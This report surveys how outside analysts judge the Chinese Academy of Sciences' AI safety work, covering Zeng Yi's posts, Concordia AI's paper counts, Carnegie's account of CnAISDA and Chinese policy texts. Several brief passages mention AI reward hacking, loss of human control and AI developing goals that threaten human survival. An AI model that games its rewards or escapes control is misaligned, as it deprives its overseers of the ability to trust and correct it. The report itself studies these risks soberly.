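# How outside analysts assess the Chinese Academy of Sciences' AI safety work

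## What the Academy does on AI safety, and who does it

The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) is China's national academy for the natural sciences. It answers directly to the State Council, the country's cabinet, and is largely publicly funded. Like Britain's Royal Society, it elects members and gives advice, but it also runs about a hundred research institutes with tens of thousands of staff. One of them, the Institute of Automation in Beijing, has produced some of China's best-known work on AI ethics and AI safety. AI safety is a broad field, but foreign attention centers on severe risks from the most capable systems, such as help with building weapons or a loss of human control.

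Three organisations have assessed this work from outside. Concordia AI, which publishes surveys of Chinese AI safety research, describes itself as an independent social enterprise (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, studies how ideas about AI travel into Chinese policy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, tracks Chinese technology using Chinese-language documents, with American national security in mind.

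Outside analysts here are those who work outside the Academy, though some are not far removed from it. Concordia AI works in Beijing, and one of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Zeng Yi, the researcher on whom most foreign accounts of CAS and AI safety rely, sat on that report's expert advisory panel.

### One name for many bodies

Each CAS institute has its own director, staff and research programme, and most of the institutes have little to do with AI. The Academy also runs universities. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, in Beijing, enrols graduate students who work in the institutes' laboratories. The University of Science and Technology of China, in Hefei, is a research university under CAS.

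CAS also elects scientists as academicians, an honour that many hold while working elsewhere. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the main Carnegie paper on the subject, names Andrew Yao, an academician and Turing Award winner, among the Chinese scientists most outspoken about AI risk. But Yao is a professor at Tsinghua University, and his work there is Tsinghua's. A scientist's link to CAS is therefore little reason to credit CAS with their work unless one knows which of its institutes, if any, employs them.

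The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, one of two organisations whose names are easily confused with that of CAS, split off from it in 1977. Its legal scholars have drafted proposals for a Chinese AI law that foreign readers sometimes credit to "the Chinese Academy". CAS as an institution was not involved in them.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a research organisation that builds large AI models. Its money comes from the Beijing municipal government and the Ministry of Science and Technology, according to Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes. (An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies or tests for risks from advanced AI.)

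The confusion has some basis here, because Zeng used to work for both academies. TU Wien DIGHUM's *Yi Zeng*, an older biography, lists him as both director of the Beijing Academy's research centre on AI ethics and a professor at the Institute of Automation. His publication list, on BrainCog Lab's *Brain-inspired Artificial Intelligence* page, names him as lead author of the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, an early Chinese statement of AI ethics. The Beijing Academy published those principles, so they belong to its record at least as much as to CAS's.

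### Four bodies, largely one team

The Institute of Automation is a state institute and fully part of CAS. Safety is a small part of its work. Zeng's group there, the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab (BrainCog Lab), works mainly on brain-inspired AI, which is designed on principles from neuroscience. The group's safety research developed alongside that programme.

The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng founded and directed, is housed in the institute and is effectively part of CAS. Its *Team* page lists seven research fellows, all employed by the Institute of Automation, and seven student fellows, six of whom are studying at the Academy's university. Its international members are five collaborating fellows based abroad, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and Vincent Müller, then at Eindhoven. The page lists no separate funder, and since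 the institute employs all the research fellows, it presumably funds the centre.

The Institute of Automation leads the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners, according to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. ("Superalignment" is the problem of keeping AI systems that are more capable than people in line with human intentions.) Liu Chao, a psychologist at Beijing Normal University, is the laboratory's deputy director, so this source is a partner's account of its own project. Liu Chao Lab's *Laboratory Profile* reports a staff of over 50 researchers, from fields that include psychology and brain science as well as AI. It also reports that the city's "innovation matrix" for AI safety, a group of seven key laboratories including this one, was publicly launched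 on 29 March 2025.

CAS leads the laboratory, but its "key laboratory" title is municipal, whereas many Chinese key laboratories are national. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City" with Core Industries* (2025) reports that the city had set up a first batch of 23 municipal key laboratories in AI by June 2025. The laboratory's published descriptions don't include a budget.

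The laboratory wants to combine alignment by "external supervision", the familiar approach in which people or other systems correct a model's behaviour, with alignment by "internal mechanism". For the internal part, Zeng argued in a July 2026 talk that a model needs a cognitive architecture with self-perception, perspective-taking and something like empathy, from which it could form its own moral judgements. Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026) summarise the talk in a China News Service report, *AI Safety Risks Stand Out as Experts Discuss "Letting AI Do Good Things"*. They add that his team had catalogued 176 types of bad human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current large models, which Zeng took to mean that many risks have yet to surface. The report does not explain how the team tested for the behaviours, so the number is hard to use except as an illustration of the approach.

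The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is separate from CAS, though it is the body most easily mistaken for part of it. It opened in September 2024 with Zeng as founding dean. According to Liu Chao Lab, Beijing's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises it. Beijing-AISI invited several institutions to contribute research teams, including CAS, Peking University, Tsinghua University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank. It also has company partners.

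It is officially a "new type of research and development institution", a category in Chinese science policy for independent legal entities that can mix public and private money and hire more freely than older state institutes. The category fits a body with company partners but doesn't show who funds it, and Liu Chao Lab names a supervisor but no funder.

The English abbreviation can also mislead, because Britain and the United States called their national institutes "AISI". The Chinese name is closer to "Beijing Foresight Institute", and Singer and colleagues write only that it functions like an AI safety institute for the Beijing municipality, which has roughly the rank of a province. China's national counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions launched in February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*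 (2025) lists the Institute of Automation as a member but not Beijing-AISI, which provides a check on the legal position.

The bodies are formally distinct but hard to tell apart in practice. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for severe AI risks, has 21 authors. Twenty list Beijing-AISI as an affiliation, eighteen list BrainCog Lab at the Institute of Automation, and seventeen list both of those and the Key Laboratory. An analyst could correctly credit the paper to either Beijing or CAS, but anyone adding up the output of the separate bodies would count the same people two or three times.

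### Zeng Yi's posts, and the move to Renmin University

Zeng's career explains much of the overlap between institutions. By the early 2020s he was deputy director of the Institute of Automation's centre for brain-inspired intelligence and co-director of a China-UK centre for AI ethics there. He was also a chief scientist at Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, according to Carnegie Council's *Yi Zeng*. (The Carnegie Council, in New York, is separate from the Carnegie Endowment.) The table lists the posts he held around 2024 and 2025, based on Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, BrainCog Lab's *Yi Zeng* and Paris Peace Forum's *Zeng Yi*.

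| Level | Posts |
|---|---|
| CAS | Professor at the Institute of Automation; director of BrainCog Lab and of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance; principal investigator at the Academy's centre for brain science; professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Beijing municipality | Founding dean of Beijing-AISI; director of the Key Laboratory, which the Institute of Automation leads |
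| National | Board member of the National Governance Committee of Next Generation AI; seat on the AI sub-committee of the national ethics committee for science and technology |
| United Nations | Member of the High-Level Advisory Body on AI; expert for UNESCO on AI ethics and for the World Health Organization on AI in health |
| Other | Founding director of the Center for Long-term AI, the Defense AI and Arms Control Network, and a cooperation network on AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals |

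Some of these bodies have more influence than others. The national governance committee belongs to the Ministry of Science and Technology and helps shape policy. The Chinese AI Safety Network, which Zeng announced in June 2024 and which is not in the table, is among the least influential. Elmgren and Guest doubted that it was much of a hub for work inside China, partly because its website was only in English.

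Until early 2026, introductions of Zeng named his CAS position first. Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi*, an account of a lecture at Peking University on 5 November 2025, describes him as a researcher at the Institute of Automation and dean of Beijing-AISI. Later that month he and Ó hÉigeartaigh launched an international research network on AI governance, and Liu Chao Lab (2025) gave him the same two titles. So did the *People's Daily* when it printed Peng and Zeng (2026), *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence*, on 9 January 2026. In February the benchmark paper by Tong and colleagues still listed his affiliations as BrainCog Lab and the Academy's university.

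By 4 July, Zeng's title had changed. Guancha's *Zeng Yi: The Risk of AI Replacing Humans and Causing Human Extinction Has Always Existed* (2026), a report on a forum in Beijing, called him head of Beijing-AISI and a chair professor at Renmin University of China's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence. His title therefore changed between February and the start of July 2026, or slightly earlier if the February paper listed an old affiliation, as papers often do.

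Whether he kept any post at CAS is less clear. In November 2026, *Voices of Wuzhen: Zeng Yi* (Xing, 2026) named his Renmin chair and omitted CAS, but this news story is weak evidence that he had left CAS, because it also omitted Beijing-AISI, which he had not left. Better evidence comes from two lists of contributors' affiliations published by the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-run body whose AI committee Zeng chairs. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* listed him under CAS and Beijing-AISI in December 2025. Eleven months later, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) listed him under Renmin University and Beijing-AISI.

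So his main job is very probably no longer at CAS. He may well keep a part-time title or still supervise doctoral students there, as is common when Chinese professors move, and these lists don't rule that out.

Zeng's change of job matters more than a professor's normally would. Singer and colleagues profile four people who helped to build CnAISDA, and only Zeng worked at a CAS institute. His work and statements up to early 2026 are fair evidence about CAS, or at least about one group in it, but his statements since July are evidence about him and Beijing-AISI instead. The Academy still has safety research. Seventeen of his co-authors on the February paper gave BrainCog Lab as an affiliation, and the Key Laboratory is a project of the institute, whoever directs it.

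### Other groups, and a word with two meanings

Zeng's group was never the only one at CAS working on AI safety. The CAS Key Laboratory of AI Safety is at the Institute of Computing Technology, another CAS institute in Beijing. Its researchers publish on the reliability and security of language models and are much less well known abroad than Zeng's group. At the University of Science and Technology of China, Chen Xiaoping, who heads the robotics laboratory, speaks and writes on AI ethics.

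The number of additional groups that belong on the list depends on how one translates the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". DigiChina points out that it forms the second half of the Chinese terms for "national security" and "cybersecurity". The Chinese term for "AI safety" also uses it.

Chen's talk at the July 2026 forum that Zhao and colleagues covered shows how broadly *anquan* can be used. He described four kinds of risk from AI, three of them as kinds of *anquan*: *anquan* in production, where opaque systems act on their own and nobody can say who is responsible for a failure; public *anquan*, where AI-run infrastructure breaks down; and the *anquan* of people's livelihoods, which AI threatens by widening social divisions. An English speaker would call the first two safety and would probably call the third economic policy, but to Chen's audience all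 three were one subject.

A count of CAS groups working on "AI *anquan*" would therefore include people who study network intrusion or content control alongside people who worry about losing control of advanced AI. Elmgren and Guest addressed this by specifying which kind of work they meant for each institution. Any figure for the Academy's "AI safety" output needs the same clarification before it can be compared with a British or American one.

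## Concordia AI's reports and the Academy's research output

Since 2023 Concordia AI has tried to count China's research on frontier AI safety, meaning work on severe risks from the most capable AI systems. Its *State of AI Safety in China* reports are the most complete count available, and CAS barely appears in their sections on research. This is probably both because CAS does relatively little work of this kind and because Concordia's method misses some of it.

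### How Concordia counts papers

The first edition came out in October 2023. According to its executive summary, reproduced in *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), at least thirteen notable Chinese labs had released preprints on AI safety in the previous year. Some researchers had written safety tests for Chinese models, but the tests did not cover dangerous capabilities.

For the second edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) built a database of papers and preprints with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors, starting in April 2023. They kept only papers on frontier models, by which they mostly meant large general-purpose models and AI models for scientific research. They left out military AI, as well as work on protecting models and data from intruders, which they class as security. They also left out many papers on smaller models,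 and acknowledge that a lot of these were relevant to safety.

Concordia AI identified the groups behind the papers by their "anchor" authors, the last two or three listed on each paper, who are usually the senior researchers who guided it. A "key research group" is any group with at least one researcher who anchored at least three papers in the database. A lab where ten professors had each anchored two papers would therefore not qualify.

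This was a much stricter standard than in 2023. Five of the thirteen groups dropped out for lack of recent papers, two Tsinghua groups became one entry, and four new groups joined the list. The fall from thirteen groups to eleven therefore doesn't indicate declining interest, and the number of papers was rising fast.

Later figures come from Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of 2024, and from EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), a press account of the July 2026 edition.

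| Period | Papers a month | Type of figure | Key groups | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | Seven-month average | 13, on a lower bar | Zhou and colleagues |
| Six months to May 2024 | Nearly 15 | Six-month average | 11 | Zhou and colleagues |
| 2024, to mid-December | About 18 | Average for the year | 24 | Concordia AI |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Single month | Not given | EconoTimes |
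| April 2026 | 57 | Single month | 28 | EconoTimes |

The rate held steady through 2024, and Concordia wondered at the time whether interest had levelled off, but the count for June 2025 was twice the 2024 average. Monthly counts are noisy because researchers tend to post papers around conference deadlines, but April 2026 doesn't look like an outlier. The American podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host spent two weeks in China in July 2026, put the total in Concordia's database at 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026 in its show notes to *Nathan Goes to China*.

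The numbers of groups are harder to compare. Concordia used the same three-paper rule in May and December 2024, but the database had grown from about thirteen months of papers to about twenty. Concordia took the increase from 11 groups to 24 as a possible sign that more researchers were specialising in safety. That may be right, but if the December count used the whole database, part of the increase came from groups having more time to publish three papers.

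After that, the number of papers grew much faster than the number of groups listed. At the rates in the table, the database held about 270 papers at the end of 2024. The 2026 edition covers July 2025 to June 2026, and a year at 36 to 57 papers a month comes to about 550. Twice as many papers should have put many more groups over a three-paper threshold, but the list grew by only four. Concordia may have raised the threshold again, or a large share of the new papers may come from people who publish on safety only once or twice. EconoTimes doesn't give the rule for including the 28 groups, so the growth in papers is much better established than the growth in groups.

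### Where CAS appears

The executive summary of the 2023 edition names no CAS group. The text of the 2024 edition names ten of its eleven key groups, and none of those ten is at a CAS institute. Tsinghua, Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University have two each, and Fudan University, Shanghai AI Lab, Microsoft Research Asia and ByteDance have one each.

The Academy's one visible contribution to research in that edition is a preprint about the misuse of AI in science, chiefly chemistry. Researchers at its university in Hefei, the University of Science and Technology of China, worked on it with Microsoft Research Asia and built a set of adversarial tests for such misuse. Zeng Yi doesn't appear in the text, even in the chapter on Chinese experts' views on AI risk. The list of acronyms includes the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences but not CAS.

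The groups that do appear were working directly on large language models. At Peking University, Yang Yaodong wrote about using weaker models to correct stronger ones, and another laboratory showed that it could read a model's representations of people's beliefs from its internal activations. A Tsinghua team attacked two leading American models with manipulated images. Shanghai AI Lab published SALAD-Bench, whose questions cover topics including biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation.

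BrainCog Lab mainly researches brain-inspired AI, which often uses smaller, specialised models. A filter for frontier models would exclude much of this research, regardless of its relevance to safety. Even without that filter, a count of technical papers would exclude Zeng's work on ethics and governance.

The overlap between BrainCog Lab and Beijing-AISI also makes it harder to attribute work to CAS. Their joint paper on ForesightSafety Bench is the kind of work Concordia counts, but a database could reasonably list it under Beijing-AISI alone, so an active CAS group's work could appear under another name.

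None of this fully explains the gap in the May 2024 edition, which came out before Beijing-AISI opened. Three papers in about a year was a low requirement for an academy with at least two institutes in Beijing that work on AI, and Tsinghua and Peking University each met it twice. CAS probably produced little safety research on large models at that point.

CAS's place in the 2026 figures is less certain. EconoTimes reports that universities account for 20 of the 28 key groups and that Shanghai AI Lab co-authored roughly one paper in ten, but it gives no comparable share for CAS. One of the Academy's institutes could be among the other eight groups, or one of its universities could be among the 20.

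### Zeng's framework for the World Internet Conference

CAS features more prominently in Concordia AI's newsletter than in its paper counts, almost always because of something Zeng did in public. *AI Safety in China #1* covered his remarks to the UN Security Council. The review of 2024 mentions CAS when it reports Zeng's statement that a new expert committee at the World Internet Conference would work on AI safety and governance.

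That committee produced a framework in late 2025, led by Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, it proposes putting the United Nations at the centre of governing frontier AI risks, and it mainly emphasises cross-border evaluations, early warning and emergency response. The three are stages of one process in which countries test models and compare results, pass on signs of danger, and have a procedure ready if something goes wrong. Each stage requires governments to share information about their own companies' most capable models, which is difficult to achieve and which an expert committee can't compel.

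The choice of the UN was predictable, since Concordia had noted in its 2023 summary that China clearly preferred to hold international discussions of AI there. Ó hÉigeartaigh's role makes the framework more than a restatement of Chinese policy, although he was already a collaborating fellow at Zeng's centre in the Institute of Automation.

The newsletter summarizes the framework without evaluating it. The same issue is more critical of other documents, noting for instance that a white paper on AI and dual-use chemicals (those with both civilian and military uses) ignores other routes to weapons of mass destruction. It also reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. Zeng's committee, by contrast, wanted early warning and emergency procedures for frontier risks.

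### Beijing-AISI's tests and the ranking of Chinese counterparts

Beijing-AISI's best-documented tool is ForesightSafety Bench, which tested more than twenty leading large models and found widespread weaknesses. The most worrying areas were AI that acts on its own, AI used in scientific research, AI in robots, social harms, and catastrophic or existential risks. The team published the benchmark for others to use.

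The general result is unsurprising, since most demanding safety tests find weaknesses in most models. The benchmark's breadth is more unusual, because few others cover both robots and human extinction. Its main limit is that a single round of testing can't show a trend, whereas Concordia runs a competing project that tests models repeatedly. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* explains that the project began in 2025 by tracking models from 15 developers for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. By May 2026, its follow-up reports showed that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter.

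*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey by Elmgren and Guest, is the best measure of how much this work raises the standing of Beijing-AISI or CAS. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published it in October 2024. The survey defines the core functions of an AI safety institute as research (including testing), standards and international cooperation, based on an earlier paper by Araujo, Fort and Guest.

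The study's list of the five most promising counterparts includes neither CAS nor any of its institutes. It includes Shanghai AI Lab, although safety is not the lab's stated focus, because of work such as SALAD-Bench and OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing models. The list also includes the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, the web version of the study, describes CAICT as having great influence over Chinese AI companies through its leading role in the main industry alliance.

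Beijing-AISI was a month old at the time, and it now has a reasonable case for inclusion on research and cooperation. ForesightSafety Bench resembles the work that earned Shanghai AI Lab its place, and the World Internet Conference framework is an attempt at international coordination, regardless of which of Zeng's positions one credits it to.

CAS is weaker on standards and on contact with industry. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs a Chinese group on AI safety that first met on 31 March 2026, and *AI Safety in China #26* lists four vice-chairs, none from CAS. One is Wei Kai of CAICT. *AI Safety in China #17* named him as Beijing-AISI's deputy director when it opened, but he represents CAICT in the group. Companies also register to have CAICT assess their models, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes, whereas a research team can test a published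 model even if its developer pays no attention.

A new version of the list should probably consider Beijing-AISI, but as a lower priority than CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab. CAS would gain little if Beijing-AISI were added, because the two are legally separate.

### Papers and deployed models

Even a perfect count of papers would measure only volume. Zhou and colleagues also tried to assess quality. They found that eight of their eleven groups had an anchor author who had received a best-paper award or nomination, or who ranked among the most-cited 2% in their subfield. They admit that these measures are "incomplete and lagging." The measures also reflect a researcher's past career, which may have been in another subject, rather than the quality of the safety papers.

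The papers don't seem to have had much effect on what Chinese companies disclose, either. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 of the models, or 3.6%, had a published safety result of their own, and only nine had one by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests privately. The share is also higher when counting developers instead of releases, with The Cognitive Revolution reporting that five out of ten publish safety evaluations.

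The podcast's host found that Chinese models had weaker safeguards than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and somewhat weaker ones than those of other American developers. He drew on Concordia's monitoring and on separate work by FAR.AI, an American safety organisation that tests how easily users can get around a model's safeguards. By then Chinese researchers were publishing about fifty safety papers a month. CAS's research is even further removed from products, because none of the nine developers belongs to it. Its researchers can affect deployed models only if companies choose to use their work or a regulator requires it.

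### Concordia's access and its ties

Concordia's analysts know the people they write about, which is hard to achieve from outside China. In their 2024 report, they state that Concordia has no government affiliation or funding. They also disclose consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and say that this work was unrelated to the report. Concordia served as deputy chief expert on the safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee. It also has access in the United States. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026.

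Of the bodies it assesses, Concordia AI has its closest relationship with Shanghai AI Lab. The two published a risk management framework together in 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, and Zhou Bowen featured at Concordia's forum in Shanghai the following July. It is reasonable to ask whether this relationship helps explain why Concordia's reports give so much attention to Shanghai AI Lab and so little to CAS.

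There is little sign that Concordia's relationship with Shanghai AI Lab distorts its counts. IAPS also rated the lab highly, and Concordia puts its database online, where anyone can check which papers it includes. Concordia's staff have also criticised the lab. In 2024, before the joint framework, they noted that the lab claimed to have reduced "reward hacking" (cases where a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted) in one of its models but had not shown how it measured success. Concordia's monitoring is unflattering to Chinese developers in general, and it publishes the results in Chinese.

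Concordia's closeness to Chinese institutions is more likely to affect its tone and choice of subject. An organisation that needs these institutions to keep talking to it has reason to describe a weak document neutrally or leave it out, and outsiders can't easily detect such omissions. Concordia also tests models itself, as Beijing-AISI does. Its figures on papers are therefore more reliable than conclusions drawn from its silence about particular institutions, and it says little about CAS.

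## Carnegie on independence, influence and Chinese views of risk

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment study how concerns about AI spread from Chinese scientists to policymakers. They discuss CAS mainly in connection with Zeng Yi and the founding of CnAISDA, the network that presents itself as China's AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues based their June 2025 account of CnAISDA on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents. Interviews are probably the only way to learn who persuaded whom, but readers can't check them as they can check Concordia's database of papers.

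### A national network centred on Tsinghua

Zeng moved early, announcing his "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, the same month that several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference first argued for a Chinese safety institute. Over the next few months, groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up their own institutes, and websites appeared purporting to represent China's official one. In a September speech at the United Nations, Zeng showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as a rough equivalent of the foreign institutes.

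When CnAISDA launched five months later, its Chinese name was one that translates word for word as the name on that slide. (The Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", unlike the official English one.) So Zeng very probably knew of the plan well before the public did, though the slide doesn't show whether the plan was his.

A Tsinghua University institute co-hosted CnAISDA's launch in Paris in February 2025, the institute's dean, Xue Lan, introduced the network, and Andrew Yao, also of Tsinghua, gave the keynote, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. CnAISDA's address and phone number are both at Tsinghua, and Singer and colleagues call the university its "intellectual and organizational nucleus." They mention Zeng as an example of the expertise the network draws from outside Tsinghua. Concordia lists the CAS Institute of Automation as one of eight founding members.

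A coalition spared the government from having to pick a winner, and Singer and colleagues don't describe the outcome as a defeat for Zeng. The coalition also cost very little. CnAISDA had no budget, staff or research teams of its own, while Britain's institute started with about £50 million a year and over 100 staff. CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in conversations abroad.

Singer and colleagues proposed judging CnAISDA's influence in China by whether top leaders would take up frontier safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July and whether concrete commitments would follow. The results met that test weakly at best. Singer and colleagues' later article for AI Frontiers described well-attended panels, including on how to verify an international agreement. Companies also repeated their December 2024 safety pledges under CnAISDA's name, but DeepSeek, which had signed the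 first time, did not. CnAISDA still had no staff or budget, and Singer and colleagues judged that it had taken "little substantive action" on global-scale risks.

### Appointment, agenda and dissent

Whether CAS's scientists are independent depends on what independence means. It could refer to who appoints and pays them, who decides what they study, or whether they may contradict the government in public.

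Carnegie's evidence on appointments and funding mostly concerns CnAISDA, whose tie to the government was unclear at first. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, wrote that it had government support but didn't say from which department. Singer and colleagues guessed that it was the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and one of the commission's officials had publicly confirmed the backing by the time of their later article. CAS is a publicly funded body under the State Council, so it isn't independent in its appointments or funding.

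Singer and colleagues observe that the presidents of Chinese universities are generally party officials, which keeps research priorities "consonant with broader national objectives." They make this point to explain why Tsinghua matters and don't extend it to CAS. It probably applies there too, since CAS is closer to the cabinet than a university is.

But calling priorities "consonant" with national aims doesn't show whether the government dictated the priorities or scientists helped to write the aims. In China, scientists often do help to write them. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, explains that academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, whereas technology executives often dominate the American debate. He gives the example of Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University who led the Politburo's first study session on AI. In 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper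 on how an AI able to improve itself might far surpass human abilities, with catastrophic results unless people took countermeasures. At the time, the regulations China was drafting dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

Researchers at CAS have also had room to study such subjects, and not necessarily on a ministry's orders. In March 2025 some of them, with the social media company Xiaohongshu, published a method for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. A person judges a critique of the system's answer, or a critique of that critique, rather than the answer itself, on the theory that each step is easier than the last. According to Concordia's summary, people in the experiments often did find this easier, while current models struggled to critique their own work.

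Carnegie's papers offer the least evidence on public dissent. In Zeng's case, the nearest thing to a test is his signing of the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in the largest AI experiments. China has not adopted a pause as policy, and Zeng went on to run Beijing-AISI and still had a seat on a national advisory committee. However, the letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, which no Chinese company was then close to building, so his signature was unlikely to upset anyone in Beijing. A harder test would be a CAS scientist criticising a Chinese ministry, a Chinese company or the army over AI risk. Carnegie's papers describe no such case, possibly because scientists were afraid to criticise them or did not want to.

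### From Zeng's warnings to the state's beliefs

The independence question matters because of an argument that foreign readers are tempted to make about Zeng:

1. CAS is a state body.
2. One of its best-known scientists warns that AI could wipe out humanity.
3. So the Chinese state shares the worry.

The first premise is true and the second is well documented. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, collected many of the relevant statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In July 2023 Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of extinction in both the short and the long term. He said the long-term risk existed because "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind." Two months earlier he had signed the Center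 for AI Safety's statement, which lists the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In April 2026 he told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough.

Zeng said much the same at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026 as he had at the UN. He said the risk of extinction had always existed because people had not yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. According to Guancha, he added that nobody could ever build an AI with a mathematical guarantee of safety, and concluded that people should never let AI make their decisions. He had moved to Renmin University by then, so his remarks are weak evidence about CAS.

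The conclusion depends on the false premise that scientists at state bodies say only what the state believes. In June 2026 the party journal *Hongqi Wengao* published three scholars' essays under the title *The Stronger AI Gets, What Do We Need More?* One of them, Yang Jianlei, wrote that panic about machines replacing humans was a misconception that came from not understanding the technology, and that AI was a tool of production with no consciousness or judgement of its own. A few weeks later Zeng warned a Beijing audience about machines replacing humans, so he and Yang can't both have been speaking for the state.

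Someone who dismisses Zeng's warnings as propaganda because the state employs him is relying on the same premise, and makes the same mistake.

The 2023 Security Council meeting allows a more direct comparison because China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, also spoke there. Zhang wanted to keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and to make sure people could press a stop button at critical moments. In the passages MIRI quotes, he worried about AI escaping human control but did not mention extinction. The *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, published Zeng's speech the next day, so the government evidently didn't mind Zeng going further than its ambassador.

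MIRI lists statements by scientists and officials together and treats them all as signs that China wants to coordinate. The list is useful for finding quotations but less useful for weighing them. MIRI was looking for encouraging statements, and it dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, four months too late. The officials' statements are also better evidence about the state than Zeng's, because using his requires an inference from who employs him.

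### The wish for a global role

Singer and colleagues at Carnegie think the experts behind CnAISDA are sincerely worried about catastrophe, but that the government's backing "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation." Sheehan had already raised the possibility that China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the agreement from the first AI safety summit in 2023, for the same reason. Signing it imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials had often said they feared being shut out of international rule-making.

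Later events fit this reading. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members include Russia and Brazil but not the United States, Britain or the EU, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026). A Xinhua commentary on the launch described its purpose as helping developing countries catch up in AI, which suggests frontier safety was not the main reason for founding it.

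The case about CnAISDA rests largely on its design, though. It launched abroad, had an English-only website and did no testing. A government that was worried about AI but had given the domestic work to another body could have set up the same kind of organization. Later Carnegie research offers some support for that alternative. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under China's internet regulator released in September 2025. The framework covers nearly thirty risks, including loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends "circuit breakers" and one-click shutdown for extreme situations to guard against loss of control.

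Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework was meant mainly for readers inside China rather than to impress foreigners. The regulator released it during the domestic Cybersecurity Week instead of waiting a week for the UN General Assembly. The first version had also led to a draft plan for Chinese technical standards within four months.

### Toleration, endorsement and adoption

A government can tolerate a view, endorse it, or act on it. Zeng's career is good evidence that the Chinese government tolerates warnings about extinction. Whether it endorses them has to be judged from official texts, whose wording has grown stronger. The most striking of these texts is Qing Yuan's 2026 article *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, published in *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal.

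| Date | Text | On extreme risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms from a science ministry committee | AI must always be under human control | Sheehan |
| October 2023 | Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative | The same principle, now with Xi's authority | Sheehan |
| July 2024 | Decision of the party's Third Plenum | Calls for a system to supervise AI safety; lists it with threats such as unsafe food and drugs | Sheehan |
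| April 2025 | Summary of a Politburo study session | "Unprecedented risks and challenges"; monitoring, warning and emergency response | Singer and colleagues |
| September 2025 | Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Loss of control and weapons misuse, with countermeasures | Sheehan and Singer |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | Measures to "forestall loss of control" | MIRI |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* article | AI might develop goals of its own and threaten human survival | Qing Yuan |

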